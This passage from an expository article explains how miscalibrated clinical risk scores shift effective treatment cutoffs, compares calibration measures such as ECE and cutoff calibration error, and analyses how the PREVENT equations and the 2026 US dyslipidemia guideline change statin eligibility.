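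| Cutoff | Effective cutoff | Net benefit, calibrated score | Net benefit, overestimating score | Treating everyone | Treating no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 0.126 | 0.117 | 0.111 | 0 |
| 20% | 8% | 0.077 | 0.048 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.026 | −0.029 | −0.333 | 0 |

At a cutoff of 40%, the overestimating score selects everyone whose true risk is above 20%. Only 36% of these people have the event, below the 40% needed to justify treatment, so treating no one would be better.

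Van Calster and Vickers also report that net benefit was less sensitive to miscalibration at cutoffs near the event rate. A score's net benefit is less likely to fall below that of a default there, because both defaults have a net benefit of about 0 and a good score has its largest lead over them. But the loss from miscalibration is not always smaller near the event rate. In the table, overestimation reduces net benefit by 0.028 at a cutoff equal to the event rate of 20%, but by only about 0.008 at a cutoff of 10%.

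At low cutoffs, predictions that were too extreme (a slope below 1) could do worse than treating everyone, and at high cutoffs they could do worse than treating no one. Overly moderate predictions (a slope above 1) never did worse than either default. This is because the average prediction in these simulations was correct. Overly moderate predictions are too low above the pivot (the risk at which predicted and actual values agree) and too high below it.

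When the cutoff t is above the pivot, everyone who crosses it has a predicted risk of at least t and an even higher actual risk. Their event rate therefore exceeds t, so using the score is better than treating no one. Because predictions are too low for these people but correct on average overall, they must be too high on average for everyone else. The others' predicted risks are all below t, so their event rate is also below t, and using the score is better than treating everyone too. The same argument applies to a cutoff below the pivot, with the two groups swapped.

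Predictions that are too close to the average still lose some of the available benefit. At a very high or very low cutoff, they may all fall on the same side, and the score then does no better than treating every case the same way. They can also cause harm if their average is wrong.

A risk score is moderately calibrated when the event rate matches the predicted risk at every value. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues prove in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* that such a score protects against harm at any cutoff, meaning that its expected net benefit is at least as high as that of treating everyone or treating no one.

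Real scores can fail in the same ways as the simulated ones. After chemotherapy for metastatic testicular cancer, surgeons often remove lymph nodes that may still contain tumour, but the operation does not help patients whose nodes contain only benign tissue. Van Calster and Vickers used data from 150 patients in Norway to develop an equation for the probability of benign tissue, then tested it on 315 patients in Indiana. The AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.77, and the calibration slope was 0.53. The equation did worse than assuming that every patient had benign tissue at cutoffs up to 15%, and worse than assuming that none did at cutoffs from 65% to 90%.

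The upper range matters more to surgeons. Crossing the cutoff means a patient avoids surgery, so a false positive is a patient who keeps nodes that needed removal. A surgeon who considers that error four times as bad as a needless operation would use a cutoff of 80%, well inside the harmful range. Recalibrating the equation removed the harm at all cutoffs. But Van Calster and Vickers recalibrated and tested it on the same 315 patients, so the improvement would probably be smaller in other patients.

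Using the NICE Framingham equation to decide whom to treat did worse than treating no one at cutoffs of around 20% and above, a range that included the British cutoff at the time.

Miscalibration can cancel out the advantage of a better predictor. In another simulation, Van Calster and Vickers added a marker that raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79. When the extended score overestimated risk, it had a lower net benefit than the original calibrated score at some cutoffs above the event rate. Comparing two models is safer if they are miscalibrated in similar ways. In the data from *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models*, poor calibration reduced the net benefit of such models but hardly changed the difference between them.

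### When small errors are expensive

The quadratic formula gives small losses for small errors only if a person at the cutoff is indifferent between treatment and no treatment. Suppose a guideline sets the cutoff at 10% although the true point of indifference is 12%. People with risks between 9.8% and 10% are then about 2 points below indifference. An error of 0.2 points now loses 19 true positives, compared with 0.9 in the earlier example. For small errors, the additional loss is roughly proportional to δ.

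An error can also help in this situation. Scores that are 2 points too low would move the effective cutoff to 12%, where it should be. When a committee has chosen a cutoff without weighing harms and benefits, nobody knows whether a given error helps or hurts. Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary in such cases.

Even a well-chosen cutoff does not suit everyone, because people have different points of indifference. If these points are spread evenly around the stated cutoff, an error harms some people more than the formula predicts and others less, but the average extra harm still grows roughly with the square of the error. However, *The continuous net benefit* (2024) notes that decision curves assume a person's preferred cutoff is unrelated to how well the model performs at that cutoff. Older patients, for example, may be more reluctant to have a biopsy. If a score overestimates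 risk mainly in these patients, the true harm is greater than the formula predicts.

The formula also assumes that each decision leaves the others unaffected. Flores and colleagues distinguish such independent decisions from those in which patients compete for a fixed number of places, such as intensive care beds. Suppose a programme has 20,000 places, and 20,000 people with an average risk of 20% should cross its 10% cutoff. An error of 2 points adds 8,000 people with an average risk of 9%. If the programme admits people in order of arrival, the additional people take about 5,700 places from the higher-risk group. The loss is equivalent to about 700 true positives, compared with 89 if places were unlimited. If the programme instead admitted the 20,000 people with the highest scores, the same error would cause no loss.

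When an error affects only one group, the average error understates how many true positives are lost. Suppose scores are 4 points too high for half the population and correct for the other half, with the same distribution of true risk in both. The average error is 2 points, and 8,000 people are on the wrong side of the cutoff, just as if everyone's score were 2 points too high. But 178 true positives are lost rather than 89, all of them in one group.

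Errors in different groups can also hide each other completely. Hoessly gives an example with 50 men, 50 women and a cutoff of 50% in an earlier version of his paper, *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026).

| Group | Number of people | Predicted risk | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 10 | 80% | 40% |
| Women | 40 | 80% | 90% |
| Men | 40 | 20% | 10% |
| Women | 10 | 20% | 60% |

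The score is perfectly calibrated overall, since 80% of the people with a predicted risk of 80% have the event, as do 20% of those with a predicted risk of 20%. Yet the men who cross the cutoff have too low an actual risk to justify treatment, and the women who do not cross it should be treated. The score's net benefit is 0.30. Treating all the women and none of the men, without using the score, would give 0.34.

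The formula can also fail when a single crossing triggers a large, fixed response. Suppose a city must shut down its water supply for a week whenever a contaminant reaches a limit that regulators set for health reasons alone. A needless shutdown costs the same however far the true level is below the limit. If the instrument reads too high by δ, the expected cost of the error is the cost of a shutdown multiplied by the probability that the true level is within δ below the limit. For small errors, this probability is proportional to δ, so the expected cost is too.

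A large response does not cause this problem if the regulators account for the losses it causes when they set the limit. A shutdown at the limit then does just enough good to justify those losses, and a needless one slightly below the limit wastes little. But the quadratic formula gives an expected loss, while for a single water supply the error will either change nothing or cause a shutdown, and the city cannot spread that loss over thousands of similar decisions.

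## Measuring calibration at the cutoff

The harm from a calibration error depends on how wrong the score is near the cutoff, so anyone who acts on a cutoff needs to measure the error there. The most widely used measure of miscalibration instead averages the error over all scores.

### Expected calibration error

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), an analyst groups cases with the same predicted risk and finds the share of each group that had the event. The difference between the two, ignoring its sign, is the group's error. ECE averages these errors, weighting each group by its size:

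ECE = Σ (nᵢ / N) × |predicted riskᵢ − observed frequencyᵢ|

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, give an example that can be read as a weather forecast. The forecast is 40% on half of all days and 60% on the other half. It rains on 20% of the days with a 40% forecast and on 80% of the days with a 60% forecast. Both errors are 20 points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.2. But someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 50% would make the same decision every day with correct forecasts, because 40% and 20% are both below the cutoff and 60% and 80% are both above it. Someone with a cutoff of 30% would be misled into carrying an umbrella on all the days with a 40% forecast, when the chance of rain is only 20%.

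ECE can also be very small when all the error is at the cutoff. Suppose a clinic treats patients whose predicted risk is at least 10%, and its score is wrong for only one group in twenty.

| Share of patients | Predicted risk | Actual risk | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | below 10% | as predicted | 0 |
| 5% | 11% | 6% | 0.0025 |
| 10% | above 11% | as predicted | 0 |

ECE is 0.0025, one eightieth of its value for the weather forecast. Yet 15,000 of every 100,000 patients cross the cutoff instead of 10,000, and the harm from the mistaken treatments is equivalent to losing 222 true positives. ECE also doesn't show the direction of the error. If the same 5% of patients had a predicted risk of 6% and an actual risk of 11%, ECE would be the same, but 5,000 patients would miss treatment.

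When scores are continuous, few patients share exactly the same predicted risk, so the analyst has to group similar scores into bins. Chance then inflates ECE, because ECE averages absolute differences and random deviations in opposite directions do not cancel. For example, if 1,000 patients have correct predicted risks of about 10% and the analyst sorts them into ten bins of 100, the observed frequencies will differ from the predicted risks by about 2.4 percentage points on average. This perfectly calibrated score would have a measured ECE of about 0.024, almost ten times that of the clinic's faulty score.

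Wider bins reduce this noise, but real errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. According to *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the best compromise is to increase the number of bins in proportion to the cube root of the sample size. Halving the estimation error then takes about eight times as much data.

### Measures built for decisions

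Hu and Wu propose measuring miscalibration by what it costs the person who trusts the score. For one fixed decision, they calculate how much the average payoff would rise if each predicted risk were replaced by the frequency actually observed at that prediction. Payoffs run from 0 to 1. With a single cutoff t of up to 50%, the loss is

loss at t = Σ (nᵢ / N) × |actual riskᵢ − t| / (1 − t)

where the sum includes only groups whose predicted and actual risks lie on opposite sides of t. This is the same as the loss in net benefit. It is 0 for the weather forecast at a cutoff of 50%, 0.071 at 30%, and 0.0022 for the clinic's score at 10%.

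The calibration decision loss is the largest such loss over all possible decisions, including those with more than two options. Hu and Wu prove that it is at most twice the loss at the worst single cutoff. For the weather forecast, the worst cutoffs are 40% and just above 60%, where the loss is 0.167, so the calibration decision loss is between 0.167 and 0.333.

They also prove that

ECE² ≤ calibration decision loss ≤ 2 × ECE

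A small ECE therefore limits the loss for everyone who uses the score, but only in absolute terms. The clinic's ECE of 0.0025 allows a loss of up to 0.005 per patient, or 500 true positives per 100,000 patients, which is a large share of the cases if the disease is rare.

How close the loss comes to either bound depends on how the scores are spread. If predictions take 100 evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, and each is one percentage point too high, ECE is 0.01 but the calibration decision loss is at most 0.0008, because each cutoff affects only the few cases within a point of it. If every case has a predicted risk of 99% and the event always happens, ECE is also 0.01, but the calibration decision loss is at least 0.005, because one cutoff can affect every case.

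The worst-case loss across cutoffs matters to a developer who does not know which cutoffs people will use with a score. A clinic that has already chosen its cutoff only needs to know the loss at that cutoff.

In *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*, Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) study a different problem, which is whether a user can predict the losses from a decision rule before using it. Their forecasts give a probability for every possible value of a quantity, such as the number of days a patient will stay in hospital. A hospital might book a new patient whenever the forecast gives the current one at least an 80% chance of leaving within three days. Each patient's forecast also implies a day by which that patient has a 30% chance of having left. Ordinary calibration requires, for example, that 30% of all patients leave by the day implied by their own forecast. Threshold calibration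 requires the same agreement separately among the patients on each side of the cutoff, for every cutoff the hospital might choose.

Sahoo and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the predicted loss of every such rule to equal its true loss. In their hospital data, a forecaster with only ordinary calibration underestimated the loss for some rules and overestimated it for others. But threshold calibration does not guarantee a low loss. A forecaster that gives every patient the same distribution, taken from the hospital's overall record, satisfies the condition but cannot tell short stays from long ones.

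Checking only one cutoff is even less likely to reveal calibration errors, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose 5,000 patients with a predicted risk of 11% have an actual risk of 6%, and another 5,000 with a predicted risk of 30% have an actual risk of 35%. Above a cutoff of 10%, the expected and observed numbers of events are both 2,050. The clinic therefore predicts its total cost correctly but still treats 5,000 people whose actual risk is too low for treatment.

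Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) introduced the cutoff calibration error, which avoids this kind of cancellation, in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* It is the largest absolute difference between the numbers of observed and expected events in any interval of predicted risk, divided by the total number of cases. For the clinic's score it is 0.0025, from any narrow interval around 11%. For the weather forecast it is 0.1, from an interval containing either forecast alone, because the differences cancel in an interval containing both.

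When the cutoff calibration error is small, no other cutoff on the same score would do much better. Suppose a false positive has a loss of t and a false negative has a loss of 1 − t. Moving the cutoff, or applying any other correction that keeps the scores in order, then reduces the average loss by at most twice the cutoff calibration error. This bound also covers treating everyone and treating no one, since these are extreme cutoffs.

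Rossellini and colleagues place their measure between ECE and the distance to calibration, which is the smallest average change in the scores that would make them perfectly calibrated:

(distance to calibration)² / 9 ≤ cutoff calibration error ≤ ECE

A small distance to calibration does not guarantee good decisions at a cutoff. In another of Hu and Wu's examples, half the cases score slightly above 50% and all of them have the event, while the other half score slightly below 50% and none of them do. With scores of 51% and 49%, the ranking is perfect, and changing every score to 50% would make the scores calibrated, so the distance is at most 0.01. But a cutoff of 52% misses every event, because no score reaches it. The cutoff calibration error is much larger than the distance, at 0.245.

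Bairaktari and colleagues seem to overstate their objection that the cutoff calibration error detects only scores that are systematically too high or too low, and misses overconfidence and underconfidence. The measure detects the weather forecast's underconfidence, because correcting 40% to 20% and 60% to 80% keeps the forecasts in order. It can miss errors that repeatedly change direction as the score rises. If patients with scores of 15.0%, 15.1%, 15.2% and so on have actual risks that alternate between 5% and 25%, the errors nearly cancel in every interval. Half of these patients should fall below a cutoff of 10%, but moving the cutoff would not separate them from the others.

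### Which measures a sample can estimate

A finite sample cannot reveal a continuous score's calibration decision loss. Bairaktari and colleagues give the example of a perfectly calibrated score spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In any sample, each score occurs only once, so the observed frequency at that score is either 0 or 1. Replacing each score with the actual outcome would appear to gain at least 1/9 of the maximum payoff, however large the sample is, although the true loss is zero. Estimating the loss at one fixed cutoff has the same problem, since every patient above the cutoff who stays healthy looks like a mistake.

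Rossellini and colleagues prove a similar result for ECE. A method can guarantee a low ECE for every kind of data only if its scores mostly take a limited number of values. Logistic regression, the usual method for medical risk equations, therefore cannot provide this guarantee.

Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, show that the calibration decision loss can be estimated if corrections are restricted to those that keep the scores in order. Requiring only that corrections change gradually with the score is not enough.

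| Measure | Guarantee for someone acting on a cutoff | Can a sample estimate it for continuous scores? |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | Limits the loss at every cutoff | No |
| Calibration decision loss | Limits the loss in every decision | No |
| Threshold calibration | Predicted cost equals true cost | Worked in experiments, but the proof leaves out sampling error |
| Cutoff calibration error | No other cutoff does much better | Yes |
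| Distance to calibration | None | Yes |

Two newer measures are meant to remove the remaining compromise. Bairaktari and colleagues propose one that covers all corrections and is nearly as easy to estimate as the cutoff calibration error, as long as users round each score to a grid before acting on it. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) claims that another measure, rankECE, can be estimated reliably and provides a useful guarantee.

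Such guarantees can be too loose for rare events. In the proposal by Bairaktari and colleagues, a measured error of 0.02 limits the loss to 0.08 per person. If only 8% of people have the event, even a clinic that treats nobody loses at most 0.08 per person.

The guarantee on an estimate's precision can be just as loose. Rossellini and colleagues prove that, with 95% probability, the estimated cutoff calibration error is within about 22.4/√n of its true value. Guaranteeing an estimate to within 0.01 would therefore require about 5 million cases. Their bound has to hold for any data, and the noise in practice is much smaller.

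*Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks* (Sadatsafavi and Petkau, 2023) describes a method that gives a smaller limit than the general formula. The method sorts patients by predicted risk and keeps a running total of observed minus expected events. For 10,000 patients with correct predicted risks of about 10%, the total stays within 67 events of zero in 95% of samples. In those samples, observed and expected events differ by at most 134 in any interval of predicted risk. That is 0.013 of all patients, compared with 0.22 from the general formula.

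### Checking a cutoff in practice

When the cutoff is known, an analyst can look directly at the scores around it. The height of the calibration curve at the cutoff is the effective cutoff. In Russell's heart risk example, the curve's height would be 6% at a predicted risk of 10%.

To draw the curve, the analyst has to average over patients with similar scores, and the chosen width of this smoothing affects the height of the curve. Sadatsafavi and Petkau note that an older check, the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, has fallen out of favor partly because its result similarly depends on the number of groups patients are sorted into, usually ten. The test also does not show the direction of the error.

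A simpler check is to choose a band around the cutoff, add up the predicted risks of the patients in it and compare this expected number of events with the observed number. The difference between the two is the running total at the band's upper end minus the running total at its lower end. This check needs no smoothing, but the band must be narrow enough to represent the cutoff. In the earlier example with a slope of 0.7, a predicted risk of 10% was accurate, but patients with a predicted risk of 20% had an actual risk of 16%. A band from 10% to 30% would understate the error at a cutoff of 20% if most of the patients in it were near 10%.

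Knowing the cutoff in advance makes an error much easier to detect. In a sample of 10,000 patients, the clinic's faulty score would give 500 people a predicted risk of 11%. The clinic would expect 55 events among them but observe about 30. The standard deviation from chance is 7 events, so the shortfall of 25 is clear evidence of an error. A test that searches for errors at every risk level, using the running total of differences between observed and expected events, would probably miss it because that total can reach 67 events by chance.

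Neither check shows how many people the error affects. To find out, the analyst recalibrates the scores and counts the people above the cutoff before and after. This count can include people whose outcomes are unknown. For example, a health service might estimate the correction from a few thousand patients with complete follow-up, then apply it to the current scores of everyone on its register. If the correction keeps the scores in the same order, the change in the count equals the number of people reclassified.

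None of these methods detects errors that cancel between two groups at every score, as they did for the men and women in Hoessly's example. The analyst has to repeat the check for each group, with fewer patients in each check.

### How many patients are needed

The standard error of an observed frequency is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the actual risk and n is the number of patients in the band. The table applies this formula at a cutoff of 7.5%. Its last column assumes that the band runs from 6.5% to 8.5% and that 4% of all patients fall within each percentage point of risk, as in the earlier cost example.

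| Patients in the band | Standard error, percentage points | Range of observed rates in 95% of samples | Patients in the whole study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.9 | 3.8% to 11.2% | 2,500 |
| 700 | 1.0 | 5.5% to 9.5% | 8,750 |
| 2,800 | 0.5 | 6.5% to 8.5% | 35,000 |
| 11,100 | 0.25 | 7.0% to 8.0% | 139,000 |

A study of 2,500 patients is therefore too small to rule out a substantial error at this cutoff. If the score is correct, 15 events are expected among the 200 patients in the band. Observing only 10 would suggest an actual risk of 5%, but chance could easily explain the difference. The error a study can reliably detect is larger than its standard error. To have an 80% chance of detecting an error of one percentage point at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 5,400 patients in the band and about 68,000 overall.

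The value of that precision depends on the question. In the earlier example with a 10% cutoff, an error of one point was equivalent to losing only 22 true positives per 100,000 people. But it moved 4,000 people across the cutoff, which matters to anyone planning staff or budgets.

Analysts need fewer patients if they assume that all the predicted odds are wrong by the same factor. They then have to estimate only the calibration intercept, and every patient provides information about the error at the cutoff. The standard error of the intercept is about 1/√Σπ(1 − π), where π is each patient's predicted risk. If π(1 − π) averages 0.08 in the study of 2,500 patients, the standard error is about 0.07, or about 0.5 percentage points at a cutoff of 7.5%. Using only patients in the band, analysts would need 2,800 of them to achieve the same precision. But if the true calibration curve bends near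 the cutoff, the estimate will be wrong despite its small standard error, and analysts can detect the mistake only by using patients with scores close to the cutoff.

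## Heart disease risk equations and who is offered a statin

Researchers have tested heart attack and stroke risk equations on hundreds of thousands of people. Their results show how far predicted risks differ from observed risks, and how many people gain or lose a treatment recommendation when doctors switch equations.

### From a predicted risk to a prescription

A doctor enters a patient's age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol levels, smoking status and a few other facts into a calculator, which gives the probability of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. The doctor then checks which risk band the result falls in. *A fibrosis-informed refinement of the intermediate-risk stratum for statin allocation* lists the four bands in the 2018 American guideline. Below 5%, patients received lifestyle advice but no drug. From 5% to just under 7.5%, doctors considered a statin if the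 patient had other risk factors, such as a family history of early heart disease. From 7.5% to just under 20%, they recommended a moderate or high dose after discussing it with the patient. From 20%, they recommended a high dose.

Some patients qualify for a statin whatever risk the equation predicts, such as those who have had a heart attack or who have diabetes or very high LDL cholesterol (the type that builds up in artery walls). A calibration error can change the recommendation only for other patients.

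### Recalibrating four equations

In *Equalization of four cardiovascular risk algorithms after systematic recalibration*, Pennells, Kaptoge and colleagues (2019) tested four equations that treatment guidelines recommended. They combined data from 86 studies from 22 countries, which had followed 360,737 people who had no cardiovascular disease at the start.

| Equation | Average error in predicted risk |
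|---|---|
| Framingham risk score | 10% too high |
| SCORE | 52% too high |
| Pooled cohort equations | 41% too high |
| Reynolds risk score | 10% too low |

All four equations ranked people about equally well, but the original versions put 29% to 39% of people aged 40 or over in the high-risk group. After the researchers recalibrated each equation to the risk factors and disease rates of the target population, all four put 22% to 24% in that group. Using the original equations, doctors would have to start 44 to 51 high-risk people on a statin to prevent one heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 37 to 39 using the recalibrated ones.

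These ranges allow a rough estimate of the benefit of the additional treatment. Suppose the equation that selected 39% of people also needed 51 treatments to prevent one event. Treating 390 of every 1,000 people would then prevent 7.65 events. Treating only the 240 selected by the recalibrated equation, at 39 treatments per event, would prevent 6.15. Treating the other 150 would therefore prevent only 1.5 more events, or one per 100 people treated, which is less than half the benefit per person among the 240.

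The Reynolds score underestimated risk on average, but recalibrating it also shrank its high-risk group, from at least 29% of people to at most 24%. One possible reason is that its predictions were too extreme, so the high ones were too high even though the average was too low.

Equations that predict different events also need different cutoffs. In the German primary care study, Grammer and colleagues calculated the cutoff at which each of their ten equations would select a quarter of the patients. It was 14.9% for a Framingham equation for all cardiovascular disease, 7.9% for the pooled cohort equations, and 1.3% for the European HeartScore, which predicts only deaths. A committee that replaces the equation but keeps the cutoff therefore changes who is offered treatment.

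### What 7.5% meant in the United States

American doctors used the pooled cohort equations from 2013. If these equations overestimate every risk by 41%, a score of 7.5% corresponds to a true risk of 7.5 / 1.41, or about 5.3%. Lowering the effective cutoff to 5.3% raises the implied ratio of benefit to harm from 12.3 to about 18, although no committee chose that figure.

American data suggest an even lower effective cutoff. *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* (Saldivar Murphy, Hershey and colleagues, 2026) used data from the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA), which enrolled people aged 45 to 84 at six American centres between 2000 and 2002. Among 6,098 participants, there were 0.50 to 0.64 times as many heart attacks and strokes over ten years as the pooled cohort equations had predicted, depending on the risk band. Diao,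 Shi and colleagues, in *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility*, cite a larger validation study in which observed risk rose by about half a percentage point for each percentage-point increase in predicted risk.

| Data | Observed risk as a fraction of predicted risk | True risk at a score of 7.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 86 studies from 22 countries | 0.71 | 5.3% |
| American validation data, White adults | 0.52 | 3.9% |
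| American validation data, Black adults | 0.56 | 4.2% |
| MESA | 0.50 to 0.64 | 3.8% to 4.8% |

The last column assumes that the error is the same fraction of every score. It probably also exaggerates how much the equations overestimate risk, because many MESA participants started taking statins during the ten years, which must have prevented some of the predicted events. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin needs to know the patient's risk without it, which is higher than the risk observed in a partly treated group.

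The American Heart Association published the PREVENT equations in 2023 to correct the overestimation. Researchers developed them from the records of more than 3 million people, compared with about 25,000 for the pooled cohort equations. PREVENT adds kidney function and drops race. A fuller version can also include long-term blood sugar, protein in the urine and deprivation in the patient's neighbourhood.

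### New equations with the old cutoff

PREVENT appeared before any guideline set a cutoff for it. In 2024, Diao and colleagues calculated what would happen if doctors adopted it and kept the 7.5% cutoff. They used a national health survey (NHANES) of 7,765 people, who represented 187 million Americans aged 30 to 79.

The average predicted risk fell from 9.0% with the pooled cohort equations to 4.6% with PREVENT. In a straight-line fit through zero, PREVENT scores were 0.43 times the older scores. By that ratio, 7.5% on PREVENT corresponds to about 17% on the pooled cohort equations, so keeping the cutoff at 7.5% would have had the same effect as more than doubling it on the older equations.

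As a result, 14.3 million people would lose eligibility for a statin and about 37,000 would gain it. The second estimate is based on only four survey participants, all with poor kidney function. Most people who would lose eligibility had not been close to the old cutoff. Their median risk was 10.4% on the old equations and 5.3% on PREVENT. When Diao and colleagues repeated the calculation with other cutoffs, the largest loss was 15.6 million people, at a cutoff of 5%.

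The percentage change depends on who is counted. Diao and colleagues counted everyone who was taking a statin or should have been, a total that fell by 17%, from 81.8 million to 67.5 million. Most of these people were eligible regardless of the equation. Among untreated people with no other reason to take a statin, the number fell by 74%, from 19.3 million to 5.0 million. Healio (2024), a medical news site, reports another projection, in which the number eligible for a statin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke fell by 38%, from 45.4 million to 28.3 million.

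In *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup*, Wright, McCoy and colleagues (2025) examined the records of 36,430 primary care patients at Vanderbilt University clinics in Nashville who were not taking statins. With a cutoff of 7.5%, switching to PREVENT reduced the number eligible from 9,541 to 2,079, a drop of 78.2%, similar to the 74% fall above. The switch made 7,483 patients ineligible and 21 newly eligible.

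The Vanderbilt data also show that the effect of a calibration error depends heavily on where patients are relative to the cutoff. The table gives average risks for all 50,123 patients in the study, including those already on statins.

| Age | Average risk, pooled cohort equations | Average risk, PREVENT |
|---|---|---|
| 40–49 | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| 50–59 | 4.8% | 2.5% |
| 60–69 | 10.3% | 4.9% |
| 70–75 | 18.8% | 8.1% |

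Scores fell most among the oldest patients, by 10.7 percentage points on average, and least among the youngest, by 0.9 points. Yet eligibility among untreated patients aged 40 to 49 fell by 97.8%, more than in any other age group. The few patients of that age who had qualified were only just above the cutoff, while many of the oldest patients scored so high that they stayed eligible even after a large reduction.

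Diao and colleagues estimated that the loss of statin treatment would cause 77,000 additional heart attacks and strokes over ten years. They assumed that only 40.5% of eligible people take a statin, so 5.8 million of the 14.3 million people who would lose eligibility would lose treatment, and that the drug prevents a quarter of these events. They also estimated that there would be 57,800 fewer cases of diabetes, a known side effect of statins. Including blood pressure drugs, for which 2.6 million people would lose eligibility, raises the estimate to 107,000 additional heart attacks and strokes.

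That figure does not show whether the old cutoff should have been kept. If 7.5% is the right cutoff for true risk, people with a true risk of 5.3% should not have received a statin, even though some of them will have heart attacks that the drug would have prevented. According to Wright and colleagues, one side of the debate welcomed the reduction for this reason, and also pointed out that doctors must treat about 78 people to prevent one event. The other side cited trials in which statins did more good than harm at risks as low as 3% to 5%. The two sides disagree about the cutoff, so both can agree that PREVENT is better calibrated.

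The new PREVENT equations probably make calibration worse for people with HIV. HIV increases the risk of heart disease, and earlier studies found that the older pooled cohort equations underestimate this group's risk. In *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Among People with HIV Using the PREVENT Equations*, Durstenfeld, McLaughlin and colleagues (2025) calculated both scores for 2,853 patients in San Francisco. PREVENT gave a lower risk for 97% of them. The share at or above 5%, the cutoff for a strong statin recommendation in this group, fell from 67.3% to 28.6%. The researchers had no data on later heart attacks, so they could not measure the error directly. But if the old scores were already too low, lowering them further increases the error.

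### The 2026 guideline

In March 2026, the American guideline adopted PREVENT and recommended statins from a ten-year risk of 5%. It also added several ways to qualify that do not depend on this cutoff:

- People aged 30 to 59 with a low ten-year risk can qualify if their 30-year risk is at least 10%.
- An LDL cholesterol level of 160 mg per decilitre or more can be enough, even at a low ten-year risk.
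- People aged 40 to 75 with HIV or moderate to severe kidney disease qualify whatever their score.
- People with a ten-year risk from 3% to just under 5% can qualify if a blood test shows inflammation.

The score is still miscalibrated, but under the HIV rule it no longer determines whether most of Durstenfeld's patients should take a statin, so the error matters much less.

*Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* (Spitz, Metlock and colleagues, 2026) applied both guidelines to 2,747 people in the national survey. The share eligible for a statin rose from 39.8% under the 2018 guideline to 54.3% under the 2026 guideline, a net increase of 11.2 million people. Under the new guideline, 12.9 million people gain eligibility and 1.6 million lose it.

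One sentence in the paper describes 43.6% of adults, or 33.9 million people, as eligible under both guidelines, but the paper's own table shows that they are eligible under neither. The table puts the number eligible under both at 29.3 million, or 37.7%. The table must be right, because only 39.8% of adults were eligible under the 2018 guideline, so 43.6% could not have been eligible under both.

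Other analyses of the same survey give larger increases. Patient Care Online's *2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline Expands Statin Eligibility to 21.5 Million More US Adults* (2026) describes a study that found 21.5 million newly eligible adults. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports nearly 25 million.

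Part of the difference comes from population size. Spitz and colleagues left out people with missing data, and their remaining sample represents only 77.8 million adults, compared with 154.5 million in the study with 21.5 million newly eligible adults. The newly eligible shares of the two populations are much closer, at 16.5% and 13.9%.

The studies also define eligibility differently. In the study of 154.5 million adults, 87.5 million were eligible under the new guideline. That total includes all 12.9 million people with a ten-year risk between 3% and 5% who had no other reason to qualify, although the guideline only suggests considering a statin for them. Spitz and colleagues counted people in this band only if they had signs of inflammation or qualified for another reason.

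### Why eligibility rose in one study and fell in another

In MESA, Saldivar Murphy and colleagues compared the old equations and the 7.5% cutoff with PREVENT and the 5% cutoff. The share of participants with a statin recommendation fell slightly, from 55.2% to 50.4%. With the basic version of PREVENT, which leaves out blood sugar, urine protein and deprivation, it fell only to 54.0%.

Their comparison included only the ten-year risk, while Spitz and colleagues included every way to qualify for a statin. The national survey also includes people in their thirties and early forties, who are too young for MESA and can now qualify through their 30-year risk. People under 50 account for 3.8 million of the 11.2 million increase.

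Based on ten-year risk alone, the share of people at or above the cutoff fell by similar amounts in the two studies. In the national survey, it fell by 4.1 percentage points, from 32.7% with an old score of at least 7.5% to 28.6% with a PREVENT score of at least 5%. In MESA, it fell by 4.8 points. The new criteria more than offset the decrease in the national survey.

The next table shows the effect of making the changes in turn. The three studies cover different populations, so subtracting one row from another gives only a rough estimate of each change's effect.

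| What changes | Lose eligibility | Gain eligibility | Net change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations only, in the national survey (Diao and colleagues) | 7.6% | 0.02% | −7.6 |
| Equations and ten-year cutoff, in MESA (Saldivar Murphy and colleagues) | 8.3% | 3.5% | −4.8 |
| The whole guideline, in the national survey (Spitz and colleagues) | 2.1% | 16.5% | +14.5 |

**Calibration.** When only the equations change, almost everyone who is reclassified moves below the cutoff, as one would expect from correcting an overestimate. In MESA, PREVENT was much better calibrated than the old equations. Observed events were 0.81 to 1.15 times the number predicted in each risk band. The improvement may be smaller elsewhere, because PREVENT's developers used MESA data.

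The two sets of equations also rank people differently, but this is hard to see with a cutoff of 7.5%, because PREVENT lowers scores so much that even people who move up in the ranking rarely rise above it. More of them do when the cutoff falls to 5%. In MESA, 506 people lost a statin recommendation and 215 gained one, so 721 people changed groups even though the total number of recommendations fell by only 291.

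Switching from the old equations to PREVENT did little to direct statins to the people at highest risk. Of the 506 people who lost a recommendation, 25 (4.9%) had a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Of the 215 who gained one, 12 (5.6%) did, too few to show a real difference. Discrimination was also nearly the same, at 0.730 for the old equations and 0.727 for PREVENT.

The differences in ranking affect some groups more than others. In MESA, the share of Black participants recommended a statin fell by 10.1 percentage points, compared with 1.0 point for Hispanic and 0.4 points for Chinese participants. PREVENT was well calibrated for Black participants in MESA, but in the validation data that Diao and colleagues quote, it underestimated risk more for Black adults than for White adults.

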